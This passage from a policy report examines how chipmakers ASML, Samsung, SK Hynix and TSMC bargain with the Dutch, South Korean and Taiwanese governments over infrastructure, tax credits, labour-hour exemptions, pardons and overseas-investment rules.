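### Could ASML have gone elsewhere?

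In April 2024, less than a month after the package, ASML and the city of Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a large new site. The letter was not a decision to build, and ASML kept up the pressure. In February 2025 Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor, said on television that the company needed clarity within two to three years on the conditions for growth in the Netherlands. He named electricity and nitrogen as obstacles. The minister replied that he was in constant contact with ASML and that work on Beethoven was well under way.

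Construction began on 8 September 2026, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, attended the ceremony. ASML (2026) said the campus would eventually cover about 350,000 square metres and could hold up to 20,000 workplaces. A first phase for at least 3,000 employees should be ready in 2029. For comparison, the company employs more than 44,500 people worldwide.

The 20,000 workplaces are a maximum that depends on "future requirements". The first phase accounts for only about 15% of them, and these 3,000 or so are not all new jobs, because ASML intends them mainly for teams that will move from its other buildings. ASML can decide on each later phase separately and compare Eindhoven with a site abroad each time. Most of the expansion that ASML warned it could build abroad is therefore still undecided, although Hsiao (2026) presented the campus as the end of the threat in *ASML chooses Netherlands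 for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*.

A threat to move ASML's existing operations would have been hard to believe. Assembling a lithography machine takes thousands of specialists who work closely with the engineers who designed it, and many of the suppliers are nearby. The cabinet estimated that there were 2.5 supplier jobs for every job at ASML. Moving the Veldhoven factory would have meant rebuilding much of that network while customers waited for machines.

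ASML could have added new capacity abroad by making more parts there and leaving final assembly in Veldhoven. It already makes light sources in San Diego and other modules in Connecticut, and its most important mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. It could also have moved some research or office jobs. A second full assembly site overseas would have been much harder, and ASML said it chose Eindhoven because key activities would stay close together in the region.

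So the credible part of the threat was that ASML would gradually place a growing share of new jobs in other countries. This is less dramatic than a departure but harder for a government to detect or stop. Officials did not need to think the loss likely, since in the earlier bargaining example a state with a lot to lose pays to prevent even an improbable loss. The threat also carried more weight because NXP and other large companies were making the same complaints.

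The start of construction does not prove that the package worked, because ASML had strong reasons to stay near its suppliers anyway. At the ceremony, it thanked the national authorities and said that the project would not have been possible without close cooperation, but it also had good reason to be polite because it wants more roads and power lines.

### Would the state have paid anyway?

The state was already paying for transport and housing around Eindhoven before ASML warned that it might expand abroad. Under the 2022 deal, the state and the region put in €1.6 billion, almost €1 billion of it from the state. A 2021 study of the motorway had led to a preferred plan, and the region wanted 100,000 homes by 2040 whatever ASML decided.

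Without the school programme, the state's share is about €1.38 billion. That is the most ASML could have won in state spending up to 2030 through its 2024 warnings, and the actual amount is probably lower. Some of the money went to projects from 2022 that needed more funding, such as the station in Eindhoven, and the state might have provided it a few years later even without the warnings.

Even so, the timing is hard to explain without ASML. The cabinet was a caretaker, and Dutch caretaker cabinets usually avoid large new commitments. This one had also just frozen the fund that paid for most of the package. Yet it agreed the deal within about two months of the January article and wrote to the company the same day. Without the warnings, Eindhoven would probably have got much of this infrastructure later and in smaller pieces, and the national training plan might not have existed in this form.

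The concession was also small for ASML. The state's €1.73 billion, spread over 2024 to 2030, is about €250 million a year for a whole region, while ASML's turnover was €33.7 billion in 2025, according to IO+. The promise of a workable place to expand was surely worth more to the company than the money. ING's economists found that worries about staff and space remained in October 2026, and the province had called the package a first step from the start.

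ASML succeeded partly because many others wanted the same things. Residents needed homes, commuters needed better roads and buses, and MPs from across the political spectrum supported the region. The case is good evidence that ASML can speed up and enlarge a policy its government already favours. It is much weaker evidence on whether ASML could make the government drop a plan it supports, such as signing a treaty to limit chipmaking equipment.

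### Regular access in The Hague and Brussels

In its letter to ASML, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat promised regular talks on export controls and other national security measures. This was the part of the package most relevant to AI policy, and it cost almost nothing. Working-level officials would meet the company every two weeks and senior officials every month. Political-level meetings every three months would set strategy, with extra meetings in urgent cases. The prime minister's department and the foreign ministry would take part.

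The purpose was to involve Dutch companies in the government's approach to measures such as the limits on sales to China. The companies had a right to be heard, but the cabinet kept the decision for itself. If another country proposed a quota on EUV machines as part of an AI pause, ASML would have a scheduled chance to comment before parliament or the public knew much about it. ASML would also know more than most officials about what the quota would do. The cabinet said in the same letter that it wanted to learn more about the industry and hire more staff, which would make it less dependent on the company's advice.

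ASML also belongs to the Semicon Board NL, where the chip industry meets the ministers for economic affairs, education, foreign trade and defence. Problems with housing, transport and electricity go to a separate body in which ministers meet regional leaders. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, the mayor of Eindhoven and a former finance minister, chaired the Brainport Foundation when the covenant was drawn up. He does not work for ASML, but he knows how the national government spends money, and the company's growth is central to his city's plans.

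Frank Heemskerk, who runs public affairs at ASML, was junior minister for foreign trade from 2007 to 2010. He later led the European Round Table for Industry, a group of chief executives that lobbies in Brussels. His career gives ASML someone who understands how ministers weigh trade against other interests, but it isn't evidence that he has changed any particular decision.

In September 2026 Heemskerk used a public debate to ask the European Union for a different kind of help. He said ASML was selling "absolutely nothing" in Europe because nobody there was building factories that needed its most specialised machines. Europe's share of ASML's revenue fell from 5% in 2024 to 1% in 2025 and rounded to zero in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026* (2026).

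Heemskerk thought that the EU relied too much on subsidies for factories and should do more to create demand for European chips. He wanted chip buyers to work more closely with manufacturers in Europe, for example on AI for industry, and said that ASML was discussing this with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. If large buyers committed to European chips, manufacturers would have a reason to build plants. Those plants would need lithography machines, so ASML would benefit without receiving a subsidy itself.

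Tom's Hardware considered Heemskerk too pessimistic, since TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden and Intel is expanding in Ireland. But none of the new European projects will make leading-edge chips with EUV. Many of the chips would also have to go to other regions for packaging, which weakens the argument that buying European would make Europe independent.

ASML has less to bargain with in Brussels than in The Hague, where the Dutch state feared losing the company's next campus. The EU is being asked to create a market while ASML is already selling all it can make to customers in Asia and the United States. ASML would lose little if the Commission refused, so it has no obvious threat to make.

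## How much do Samsung and SK Hynix get from the government in Seoul?

Samsung and SK Hynix have won large tax credits, a law to support their industry and a promise of power and water for new factories. They have not won a blanket exemption from the legal limit on working hours, although officials approve nearly every exception they request. South Korean presidents also want things from the companies, above all factories in poorer regions, and can press them harder than the Dutch cabinet could press ASML. Families run both business groups, and the courts have sent the heads of both to prison.

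### How the companies reach the government

A South Korean president who wants an investment promise can call Lee Jae-yong, who heads Samsung, or Chey Tae-won, who heads SK Group. Neither man's family owns most of its chip company, but each man can commit his whole group to an investment plan. At ASML, a Dutch minister has to deal with managers who answer to thousands of shareholders. The Lee and Chey families want to keep their control. In December 2026 SK moved Chey's eldest daughter to the council that coordinates the group's strategy, and some business observers saw a step towards succession, according to 오마이뉴스's *최태원의 '성장과 내실' 인사* (2026).

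Controlling families also have interests that their companies don't share. Inheritance tax takes half of the largest estates, and more when the heirs receive a controlling stake. After Lee Jae-yong's father died in 2020, the Lee family owed more than 12 trillion won. A lower rate would help the family keep control of Samsung but would not make memory chips cheaper.

Chey has also led the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry since 2021. HeadTopics' *2026 미래경제포럼서 한일 경제연대 가속화 신호*, a summary of a news agency report, still called him the chamber's chairman in November 2026. According to 아시아투데이's *연초 글로벌 행보 최태원* (2026), the chamber gained influence when a rival, the Federation of Korean Industries, lost it, and is now a main channel between government and business. The federation had discredited itself by collecting company donations for foundations linked to a friend of President Park Geun-hye.

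In February 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said he would hold to account those responsible for a press release from the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the industry ministry began an audit. The release had used unreliable figures from a British migration consultancy to claim that inheritance tax was driving rich Koreans abroad. Nine days after the release, the chamber's chairman, Chey Tae-won, suspended its events and made all its executives face a vote of confidence, as 경향신문's *'허위 자료 논란'에 최태원 대한상의 회장* (2026) reported. The chamber dismissed four executives in March, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

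Chey kept his post, but he told staff to work on national tasks such as regional development and jobs for young people, which were also the president's priorities. A lobby that a ministry can audit has to be selective about which policies it opposes, and the chamber had chosen to oppose a tax that affects owners more than factories.

Other associations divide up the work, with the Korea Enterprises Federation handling labour questions. Its chairman promised in February 2026 to keep pressing for more flexible working hours, according to 이, 권 and 김 in *경제단체 릴레이 총회…손경식 경총 회장 5연임*. The companies can therefore leave unpopular demands to an association that speaks for all employers.

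Samsung and SK Hynix also meet the president directly. The Korea Times' *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub* (2026) reported that President Lee had decided to chair monthly meetings on the new chip cluster in the southwest. ASML's political-level talks, by comparison, take place every three months. Monthly meetings let the two companies complain quickly about a slow permit, but they also let the president ask why the companies haven't started building.

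Some people have held both public office and senior jobs in industry. In August 2026 the chamber nominated Kim Jeong-il as its executive vice-chairman. He had run the industry ministry's semiconductor and display division and later its trade strategy before becoming head of external relations at SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *대한상의 신임 상근부회장에 김정일 前 산업부 전략실장 내정*. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, ran a maker of power-plant equipment before joining the cabinet. Ko Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker active on chip policy, used to run Samsung's mobile phone business. But the cabinet also includes a former union leader, the labour minister Kim Young-hoon.

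### Prison and pardons

The Samsung bribery case began with the 2015 merger of two group companies, Cheil Industries and Samsung C&T. Lee Jae-yong owned 23% of Cheil but no shares in Samsung C&T, which held about 4% of Samsung Electronics. Merging the two on terms that favoured Cheil's shareholders strengthened his control of Samsung Electronics. An American hedge fund tried to stop the merger, but the state pension fund, which owned about 11% of Samsung C&T, voted for it. The courts later convicted a former health minister and the pension fund's chief investment officer of improperly securing that vote.

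Samsung had meanwhile paid for horses and riding lessons for the daughter of Choi Soon-sil, a close friend of President Park, and given money to a winter sports centre that Choi's family ran. Parliament impeached Park in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March.

South Korean courts disagreed about whether Samsung had sought favours from Park or been pressured into paying. The trial court sentenced Lee to five years in prison in August 2017. In February 2018 an appeal court suspended his sentence and freed him, saying that Park had bullied Samsung's managers. The Supreme Court rejected much of that reasoning in August 2019. It counted three horses and the sports centre money as bribes and found that Samsung had sought Park's help with Lee's succession. In January 2021 the Seoul High Court put the bribes at 8.68 billion won, about US$8 million, and sent Lee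 back to prison for two and a half years. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in a separate case about the merger itself.

Both accounts are partly right. Samsung wanted something only the state could give, and Park could demand money because the company knew she could harm it. The same investigation also found demands that got companies nothing in return. Dozens of large companies donated to two foundations that Choi controlled, and the courts treated those donations as the result of pressure from the president, not as bribes. A court also convicted Park for asking SK for another 8.9 billion won, which SK did not pay.

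The pardons show what the government needed from business leaders in return. Lee left prison on parole in August 2021, after serving just over half his sentence. The office of President Moon Jae-in, who had promised not to pardon serious economic crimes, said many people wanted Lee to help with semiconductors and vaccines. Business associations, including Chey's chamber, asked for a full pardon the following spring. Moon did not grant it, but his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, did in August 2022. The justice ministry said the country needed business leaders to overcome an economic crisis. The pardon lifted a five-year ban on Lee's employment at Samsung, and he became executive chairman that October.

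Chey has been pardoned twice, first in 2008 after a conviction for accounting fraud. In 2013 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for embezzling more than 40 billion won from SK companies, and Park pardoned him in August 2015, again for the sake of the economy.

Eleven days after Chey's release in 2015, SK announced 46 trillion won of investment in chip factories at a ceremony that Park attended. Eleven days after Lee's parole in 2021, Samsung announced 240 trillion won of investment over three years. Neither company could have planned so much in eleven days, so both were probably announcing projects they had already planned. Even so, the timing gave each president a public justification for freeing a billionaire.

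These pardons were a victory for the owners, who could point to the economy's dependence on their companies, but it is hard to call them a victory for the chip companies themselves. Samsung Electronics kept making chips while Lee was in prison, and its other shareholders might have been happy with a chairman who had no criminal record. But a president also has leverage to ask for a factory from an owner who has needed a pardon, or whose children may one day need a favourable ruling on a merger.

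### Tax credits and a rule for SK

Much of South Korea's support for chipmakers comes as tax credits, which cut a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on factories and equipment. The rates rose three times in just over two years.

| Credit on chip factories and equipment | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 2021 | 6% | 16% |
| Law of December 2022 | 8% | 16% |
| Law of March 2023 | 15% | 25% |
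| Law of February 2025 | 20% | 30% |

The rise from 8% to 15% is the best evidence that the industry can change a minister's mind. A ruling-party committee, led by a lawmaker who had been a Samsung executive, wanted 20% for large companies. The finance ministry resisted because of the lost revenue, and parliament settled on 8% just before Christmas 2022. Business groups complained, and within a week President Yoon told the ministry to reconsider. On 3 January 2023 the ministry proposed the 15% it had just argued against, and parliament, where the opposition had a majority, passed it in March. For 2023, companies could claim a further 10% on any increase over their average investment of the previous three years. The rate for large companies rose to 20% two years later.

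Raising the tax credit from 8% to 20% is worth 1.2 trillion won to Samsung or SK Hynix on a factory costing 10 trillion won. But a company can use the credit only when it owes tax. Samsung Electronics made a loss in South Korea in 2023 and owed no corporate tax for that year. Large companies must also pay a minimum tax whatever their credits, though they can carry unused credits forward for ten years. The credits were therefore worth least when memory prices were low and became very valuable in the boom of 2026.

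American policy also contributed to the reversal. A US law enacted in August 2022 offered a 25% tax credit for chip factories built in the United States. Korean ministers could see that 8% was low by comparison, so the companies did not have to threaten to leave.

SK Hynix also sought help with a rule that hardly affects Samsung. South Korea limits how far a family can extend its control through layers of companies. SK Hynix is two layers below its group's holding company, so it must own 100% of any domestic subsidiary and can't bring in outside investors to share the cost of a factory. In December 2025 the finance ministry announced a plan to lower the minimum to 50% for advanced industries. A subsidiary could then raise money from investors, build the factory and lease it to SK Hynix.

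The plan needed a change in the law, and it required the competition authority to approve each case and the company to invest outside the Seoul region. These conditions fit the model of a state that helps companies on its own terms better than the tax credits do, since any chipmaker can claim the credits for a factory it would have built anyway. SK Hynix was also preparing to list shares in the United States, and analysts expected the sale to raise 10 to 15 trillion won, according to 아시아투데이. The looser rule would let it pay for factories while selling fewer shares, which would help the Chey family keep control.

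### A chip law without its labour clause

South Korean law limits the working week to 52 hours, made up of 40 regular hours and 12 hours of overtime. The limit took effect in stages from July 2018. Chip companies have long argued that it does not suit research, because their engineers may need to work very long hours for a few weeks when a new product has too many defects or a customer changes a specification.

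The companies hoped the Special Semiconductor Act would exempt them from limits on working hours. Parliament argued about it for 18 months and passed the act on 29 January 2026 without the exemption, after strong opposition from labour groups. In an added opinion, lawmakers said that the industry needed more flexible hours and that a committee would discuss the matter further, The Korea Herald reported.

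The companies still got most of what they wanted. The act created a presidential commission on chips, a separate account to fund the industry and a legal basis for skipping some permits and feasibility studies. It also let the state support chip clusters outside the Seoul region, which became important five months later.

오마이뉴스's *'초광역특구 주52시간 예외'에 이 대통령 "실익 없는데 굳이?"* reported President Lee's later account of how the clause disappeared. Lee, who led the Democratic Party during the dispute, said he had told the companies that they could have an exemption only if they still paid 1.5 times the normal wage for the extra hours. By his account, this differed little from the exceptions they could already use, and they gave in without much resistance because they could not admit that they wanted to pay less.

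The president had a reason to give this account, since it makes his party's refusal look harmless. The account also fits poorly with a bill from Ko, the former Samsung executive, which would exempt chip researchers across the country but guarantee extra pay for overtime, according to Herald Business. If employers wanted only cheap overtime, the industry's allies would have no reason to propose guaranteeing that pay.

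### Forty-five approvals from 46 requests

A company can already exceed 52 hours a week for a limited time for reasons the law accepts, such as a sudden rise in work or research that matters to national competitiveness. The workers must agree, and the local labour office must approve the request, normally within three days. In March 2025 the labour ministry extended each approval for chip research from three months to six. With a renewal, a team can work longer hours for up to a year.

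Chip companies made 46 such requests for research in 2025, and officials approved 45. They approved all 25 from Samsung and all three from SK Hynix, according to labour ministry data that 서울신문 (2026) obtained through a ruling-party lawmaker. The approval rate across all industries was also above 90%, so officials were not favouring chipmakers.

A company can therefore lose in parliament and still get much of the extra work it wants. Samsung's engineers work the extra hours, and the unions keep the limit that protects everyone else. The exemption was a public question of principle, and two large union federations could mobilise against it. The length of an approval is an administrative detail that few voters will ever hear about, and according to the theory of quiet politics, companies should do well on such issues.

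The figures do not prove that the cap is harmless. They leave out requests that companies never made because the paperwork was not worth it or because workers refused. They also count requests rather than people, and one request may cover a large team. An industry representative told Seoul Shinmun that work on HBM can increase suddenly with a customer's demands or testing schedule, so the speed of a decision matters as well as the result. The industry minister has objected that companies must disclose details of sensitive projects to get permission.

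An approval is also worth less than a right, because a less friendly labour minister could shorten the period or reject more requests without going to parliament. Companies that plan research years ahead would give something up to remove that risk.

SK Hynix led the world in HBM in 2025 while requesting only three exceptions to the 52-hour week, far fewer than Samsung, which was trying to catch up. That is harder to reconcile with the companies' case, since SK Hynix might have asked more often if the limit were a serious handicap in the most competitive part of the memory business. But it may have used other flexible schemes or made broader requests.

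### Did the companies choose Gwangju?

On 29 June 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix announced that they would invest 800 trillion won (about US$522 billion) in new chip factories in the southwest, where neither company had ever had one. Each would build two memory plants. President Lee denied that the government had pressed them to invest there. He said that companies care about growth and profit and that the region offered plenty of water and renewable energy, according to 강 (2026), in *호남에 800조… 반도체 메가시티 뜬다*.

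The idea was public long before the companies admitted to it. They had already pledged 960 trillion won between them for a chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul. In December 2025 the climate minister questioned whether Yongin should go ahead, because its factories would need about 15 gigawatts, the output of some 15 nuclear reactors. Days later, in his New Year's address, President Lee proposed a "southern semiconductor belt". The industry ministry refused to consider moving the Yongin cluster (Lee, 2026, *Industry Ministry backs Yongin for world's largest chip cluster, snubs relocation push*).

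In early June, just after local elections, the region's incoming leader said the prime minister had told him that "something is coming". Samsung and SK Hynix said they knew nothing about it. At the time, reports suggested that the region would get packaging plants rather than full factories, which need more power. Chey told a forum in Tokyo that SK would build where it could find power, water, land and people. "If it can't be done in Korea, we may have to go abroad," he added, according to The Korea Herald's *Why Korea's chip boom is stirring hopes far from Seoul*.

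Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site* that SK Hynix was still comparing the southwest with overseas sites three days before the announcement. At the ceremony, Lee Jae-yong named the city of Gwangju as Samsung's candidate, while Chey mentioned only "the southwest", according to SBS's *삼성은 광주, SK는 서남권…반도체 생산 벨트 구축 공식화*. SK may have been holding out for better terms, or it may not have finished its study.

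The companies did have a business reason to look beyond Yongin. AI had raised demand for memory so much that SK Hynix no longer thought Yongin would be enough, and the president said the existing sites had reached their limits. Finding power for another large cluster near Seoul would have been difficult. Samsung said it favoured Gwangju because it expected good infrastructure, staff, living conditions and "many incentives", according to 아시아투데이's *삼성·SK, 서남권에 895조 투자 구체화…국가 경제지도 새로 쓴다*. SK Hynix said only that it expected the region to meet a chip cluster's requirements.

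The companies seem to have had more say over the exact site. On 6 July a meeting under the president settled on Gwangju's airport, which the military also uses. His chief of staff said the companies had called it the most suitable candidate. The state owns the land, which is flat and close to the city centre and a high-speed railway station. It covers 8.26 square kilometres, more than twice the area of the main alternative, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung, SK hynix pick Gwangju fab site* (2026).

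Most likely, the government chose the region and the companies chose the site. The companies needed more capacity anyway, but the president had named the south six months earlier, the region is the Democratic Party's traditional stronghold, and neither company had publicly shown interest in building there. If they had been free to choose, they would probably have looked first near their existing factories. The state had leverage because a chip factory anywhere in South Korea can't run without state permits and power lines.

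### What the state offered for it

The government offered the companies incentives to go south. At a second ceremony, in Gwangju on 30 June, it promised 6.3 gigawatts of electricity, land in under five years instead of about ten, and lower taxes for companies and workers in the regions. According to 강 (2026), in *김정관 "전남광주에 800조 반도체 투자…160만명 일자리 생긴다"*, it would also create a special zone with fewer regulations and pay up to 100% of the cost of power and water there. Much of the Korean offer goes to the factories themselves, unlike the Dutch money for Eindhoven.

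The same day, Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip business, thanked the government for promising power and water and asked it to support nuclear and gas plants as well, because wind and solar power are intermittent. His request is in tension with the president's claim that renewable energy was one of the region's main attractions.

The companies may value what they got at Yongin even more. They had feared losing the project to the south, but they ended up with projects in both places. Six months after a minister questioned the Yongin project, the government promised to speed it up, from land purchases to power lines. It planned to finish factories up to 12 years early, in the mid-2030s instead of the 2040s, and to double chip capacity in the Seoul region within five years. President Lee also told officials to shorten environmental reviews and to begin compulsory land purchases while still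 negotiating with owners.

In return, the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no duty to build. Including other projects, Samsung and SK promised 4,755 trillion won of domestic investment, well over a year of South Korea's output. SK's two largest items, data centres and chips, come to about 2,100 trillion won, but it promised to spend "more than" 100 trillion won a year for ten years, which at the minimum would cover less than half of that total. Much of the rest depends on customer demand in the 2030s.

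Experts also raised practical doubts at a debate in parliament's offices in July. They said that engineers with advanced degrees were concentrated south of Seoul and that Gwangju would suit AI data centres better than chip factories. They compared 19.1 gigawatts of demand with 14.2 gigawatts of effective generating capacity. The industry ministry answered that the country needed more than one chip centre, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK 800조 호남 반도체…"호남은 AI 데이터센터가 적합"*. The air force also has to move its training base before construction can begin on the site.

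The companies made their promises in June, when Korean share prices peaked before their slump. If demand for memory falls, Samsung and SK Hynix can delay the southwestern plants at little legal risk, but President Lee will have to explain to voters in his party's heartland why the airfield is empty. The government therefore has its own reason to want AI companies to keep buying memory. A limit on HBM under an AI pause would threaten a project that Lee has promised in person, even if neither company objected to the limit.

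### The labour exemption comes back

The cluster also reopened the dispute that the companies had lost in January. Yi (2026) reported in *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* that, from the end of June, the industry ministry used suggestions from business groups to draft four exceptions to labour law for the new zone. One would lift the 52-hour cap for chip researchers. The others would allow longer temporary contracts, more agency workers and longer periods for averaging working hours. Both union federations objected that exceptions for one zone would spread to the whole country.

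Though a former union leader, the labour minister said in August that it was "perfectly legitimate" to discuss more flexible research hours (Jung, 2026, *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized*). But his ministry maintained that existing approvals already met the need. He also helped Samsung on a less visible issue by rejecting a claim by one of its unions that it had a right to bargain over the cluster itself.

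The Democratic Party introduced a bill for the regional zones on 20 October. It would let employers and researchers in the top 3% of incomes agree in writing on hours, breaks and overtime outside the normal legal limits. The party's floor leader said the party would also submit a version without the labour exemptions and let parliament work out a final text, with no deadline (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). Submitting both versions lets the party support the cluster without choosing between the companies and the unions.

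Two days later the industry minister told parliament that the law had to include the exemptions, according to *김정관 산업장관 "메가특구법에 '주52시간 예외' 포함돼야"* (이, 2026). He argued for them again on 25 November, after a visit to Shenzhen, where a Korean researcher had told him that projects that took a year in South Korea took three months in China. *김정관 "中에 R&D부터 밀린다"…주52시간 특례 '반도체부터'* (안, 2026) reported that he wanted to start with chips. He said that the change would not cut pay or weaken health protection and would apply to researchers earning around 100 million won a year (about US$68,000), according to CNA's *South Korea minister pushes longer R&D hours to keep pace with China*.

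The minister's comparison with China is weaker than it sounds. *중국 다녀온 장관의 아찔한 발언*, a critical commentary in 오마이뉴스, calculates that Chinese law allows an average of only about 48 hours a week, less than South Korean law does. Many Chinese technology companies have ignored that limit, but China's highest court declared their 72-hour weeks illegal in 2021. The minister had also said that Koreans lost time to "fake work" such as paperwork before starting the real task. Longer hours would not fix that. Even a team that worked 72 hours a week instead of 52 would need about nine months to finish a year's project, rather than three.

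The industry ministry has been the companies' most reliable ally in government. It defended Yongin in January, drafted the labour exceptions in the summer and argued for them in the autumn. The companies rarely had to make the case in public. But the ministry cannot decide alone, and President Lee has so far encouraged his ministers to argue instead of settling the matter, saying in August that if they did not fight, the public would.

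On 29 November the president said the exemption would bring little practical benefit, since four existing schemes already allowed flexible hours and the government could widen them by decree. He saw the dispute between the companies and the unions as symbolic. But he also said that companies needed some reason to move to the regions, and that the state should perhaps allow an exemption where local people agreed to it in a vote or through their council.

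His condition would move the decision from the national unions, which have stopped the exemption so far, to a region that badly wants the factories. The companies would also have more to offer in return for the clause than in January, when they had little. They have not yet started building in Gwangju, and the president wants the cluster finished before his term ends in 2030, so he cannot wait long for them to start.

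## Who has the upper hand between TSMC and the government in Taipei?

TSMC began as a government project. In the 1970s a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1985 ministers recruited Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, to run the laboratory, and soon asked him to start a chip company. When TSMC opened in 1987, the government supplied about 48% of the money. The Dutch company Philips put in about 28%, and ministers talked reluctant Taiwanese businesses into providing the rest.

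The state has since sold most of its shares. Its National Development Fund keeps about 6% and a seat on the board. The stake is too small to control the company, but the seat gives the government early knowledge of TSMC's plans. Kung Ming-hsin represented the fund on TSMC's board when he headed the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency. He is now economy minister, and his ministry decides whether TSMC may invest abroad.

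The ministry has used that power firmly where China is concerned, but in friendlier countries TSMC has usually announced what it wants to build and the ministry has approved it afterwards.

### The power to refuse

A Taiwanese company needs permission before it makes a large investment abroad. This requirement used to depend only on the investment's size, with a threshold of NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million), according to Taipei Times (2025). Any chip factory costs far more than that. In April 2025 parliament amended Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation so that the country or technology involved could also trigger a review.

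Taiwan's presidential office (2025) published the new text in May. The text lets the ministry refuse all or part of an investment that would affect national security, harm the economy or interfere with an international agreement. The ministry can also refuse if the company has broken labour law and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved. It can attach conditions to an approval, and later order the company to change or withdraw the investment.

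A company that invests without approval can be fined up to NT$1 million, and up to NT$10 million each time it ignores an order to correct the violation. Even the larger fine is only about US$300,000, so an order to withdraw the investment would be a far greater threat to TSMC.

Parliament let the cabinet decide when the new article takes effect. In December 2025, the statute on the Ministry of Economic Affairs website still had no effective date for the article.

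### A rule that keeps changing

The best-known limit on TSMC, which does not appear in the statute, requires its foreign factories to stay behind the newest production process it runs in Taiwan. Officials call the limit N-1 when the required gap is at least one generation and N-2 when it is two.

Ministers have disagreed about which version of the rule applies, and sometimes about whether a rule exists. In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told parliament that TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips abroad (Taipei Times, 2024). Two months later he dismissed a two-generation limit as "old-time rules" and said private businesses should make their own decisions, according to Taipei Times.

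By March 2025 the head of the National Development Council was telling parliament that N-1 did apply to TSMC's American investment (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). The premier tied N-1 to the amended statute a month later. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy science minister, then described a stricter N-2 rule, under which TSMC could use only its 1.6-nanometre process abroad if it developed a 1.4-nanometre process at home. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* pointed out that this could mean a lag of two or four years, depending on how one counts generations.

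Kung gave yet another account in February 2026. In 聯合新聞網's *台積日本廠直攻3奈米 經長：台灣產業不會「空洞化」*, he said the government had written the N-1 rule for investment in China. Officials also ask companies to follow it elsewhere, he said, but companies develop a process and reach mass production in Taiwan before moving it abroad anyway.

If Kung is right, the rule has little effect on TSMC, because the company would keep its newest process near its research engineers anyway. Its compliance then doesn't show that the government has constrained it. The rule would constrain TSMC only if the company wanted to start a new process abroad, or move one there sooner than the ministry liked.

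The lawyer Chen Yen-po thinks even the legal basis is unclear. He told Focus Taiwan (*Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions*, 2025) that only TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, faces specific restrictions, under the law on relations with the mainland.

Investment in China has had written rules for much longer. *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025) traces them to guidelines from 2002, which send sensitive chip projects to a task force that may include the security agencies. When TSMC built its first Chinese factory, in Shanghai, Taiwan's government limited it to old processes. It did not allow a 0.18-micron process there until the end of 2006, when TSMC was three generations ahead in Taiwan. Chinese competitors had no such limit, so the state put TSMC at a disadvantage that the company would have preferred to avoid.

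### The change of plan at Kumamoto

In June 2024 the ministry approved US$5.26 billion for TSMC's second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which would make 6- to 12-nanometre chips. One reason it gave was that TSMC would still make its most advanced chips in Taiwan (Wang, *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*).

In February 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told the Japanese prime minister in Tokyo that the factory would make 3-nanometre chips instead, citing demand for AI. Taiwan had not yet approved the change, but Kung defended it at a press conference at about the same time. He said that TSMC's most profitable production would stay in Taiwan, and the cabinet's spokeswoman added that the island would keep 80% of the world's advanced capacity.

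The ministry approved the new plan on 31 March. Tseng and Shih (2026) reported in *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* that the factory should start production in 2028 and make 15,000 wafers a month. At the same meeting, the ministry let TSMC put US$30 billion into a subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands, mostly to hold bank deposits and dollar bonds.

Whether Kumamoto satisfies the rule depends on the date used. When the ministry decided, TSMC was already mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so 3 nanometres was one generation behind, which meets N-1 but not N-2. By 2028 TSMC should also be making 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and the same factory would then be two generations behind and meet N-2. The ministry could have used the stricter reading to delay the project or ask for something in return, but there is no public sign that it did.

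Even so, the case is weak evidence of leverage. Kung supported the change before his ministry had approved it, so TSMC did not have to overcome his opposition. The government also had its own interest in good relations with Japan. And the Japanese factory will still depend on Taiwan, because Japan has no large-scale CoWoS packaging and the finished wafers will have to go to TSMC for that step.

### Has the ministry ever said no?

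The public record consists mostly of approvals. In July 2026 the economics ministry let TSMC invest another US$20 billion in its American subsidiary, the sixth such approval. 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026) gives the total as US$44 billion. TSMC had announced US$165 billion of American investment by March 2025, so it still needs permission to send much of the money, which would give a minister who wanted to slow the expansion several more chances to do so.

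A list of approvals can't show how strict the ministry is, because TSMC can find out informally what officials will accept, and a plan it dropped after a private warning would never appear as a refusal. Still, the company is confident enough to announce investments before the ministry approves them. After it promised a further US$100 billion for the United States in July, an opposition lawmaker asked Kung whether TSMC had even applied, as 三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026) reported.

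The opposition wants to take some of this discretion away. The Kuomintang (KMT), which has a parliamentary majority together with a smaller party, said in February 2026 that it would propose a chip security law. The law would limit the size of overseas factories and require parliament's approval before advanced chip technology went abroad (Wang and Shih, 2026, *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*). One of the party's advisers, a former TSMC engineer, said this would protect the technology from foreign pressure and bad political decisions.

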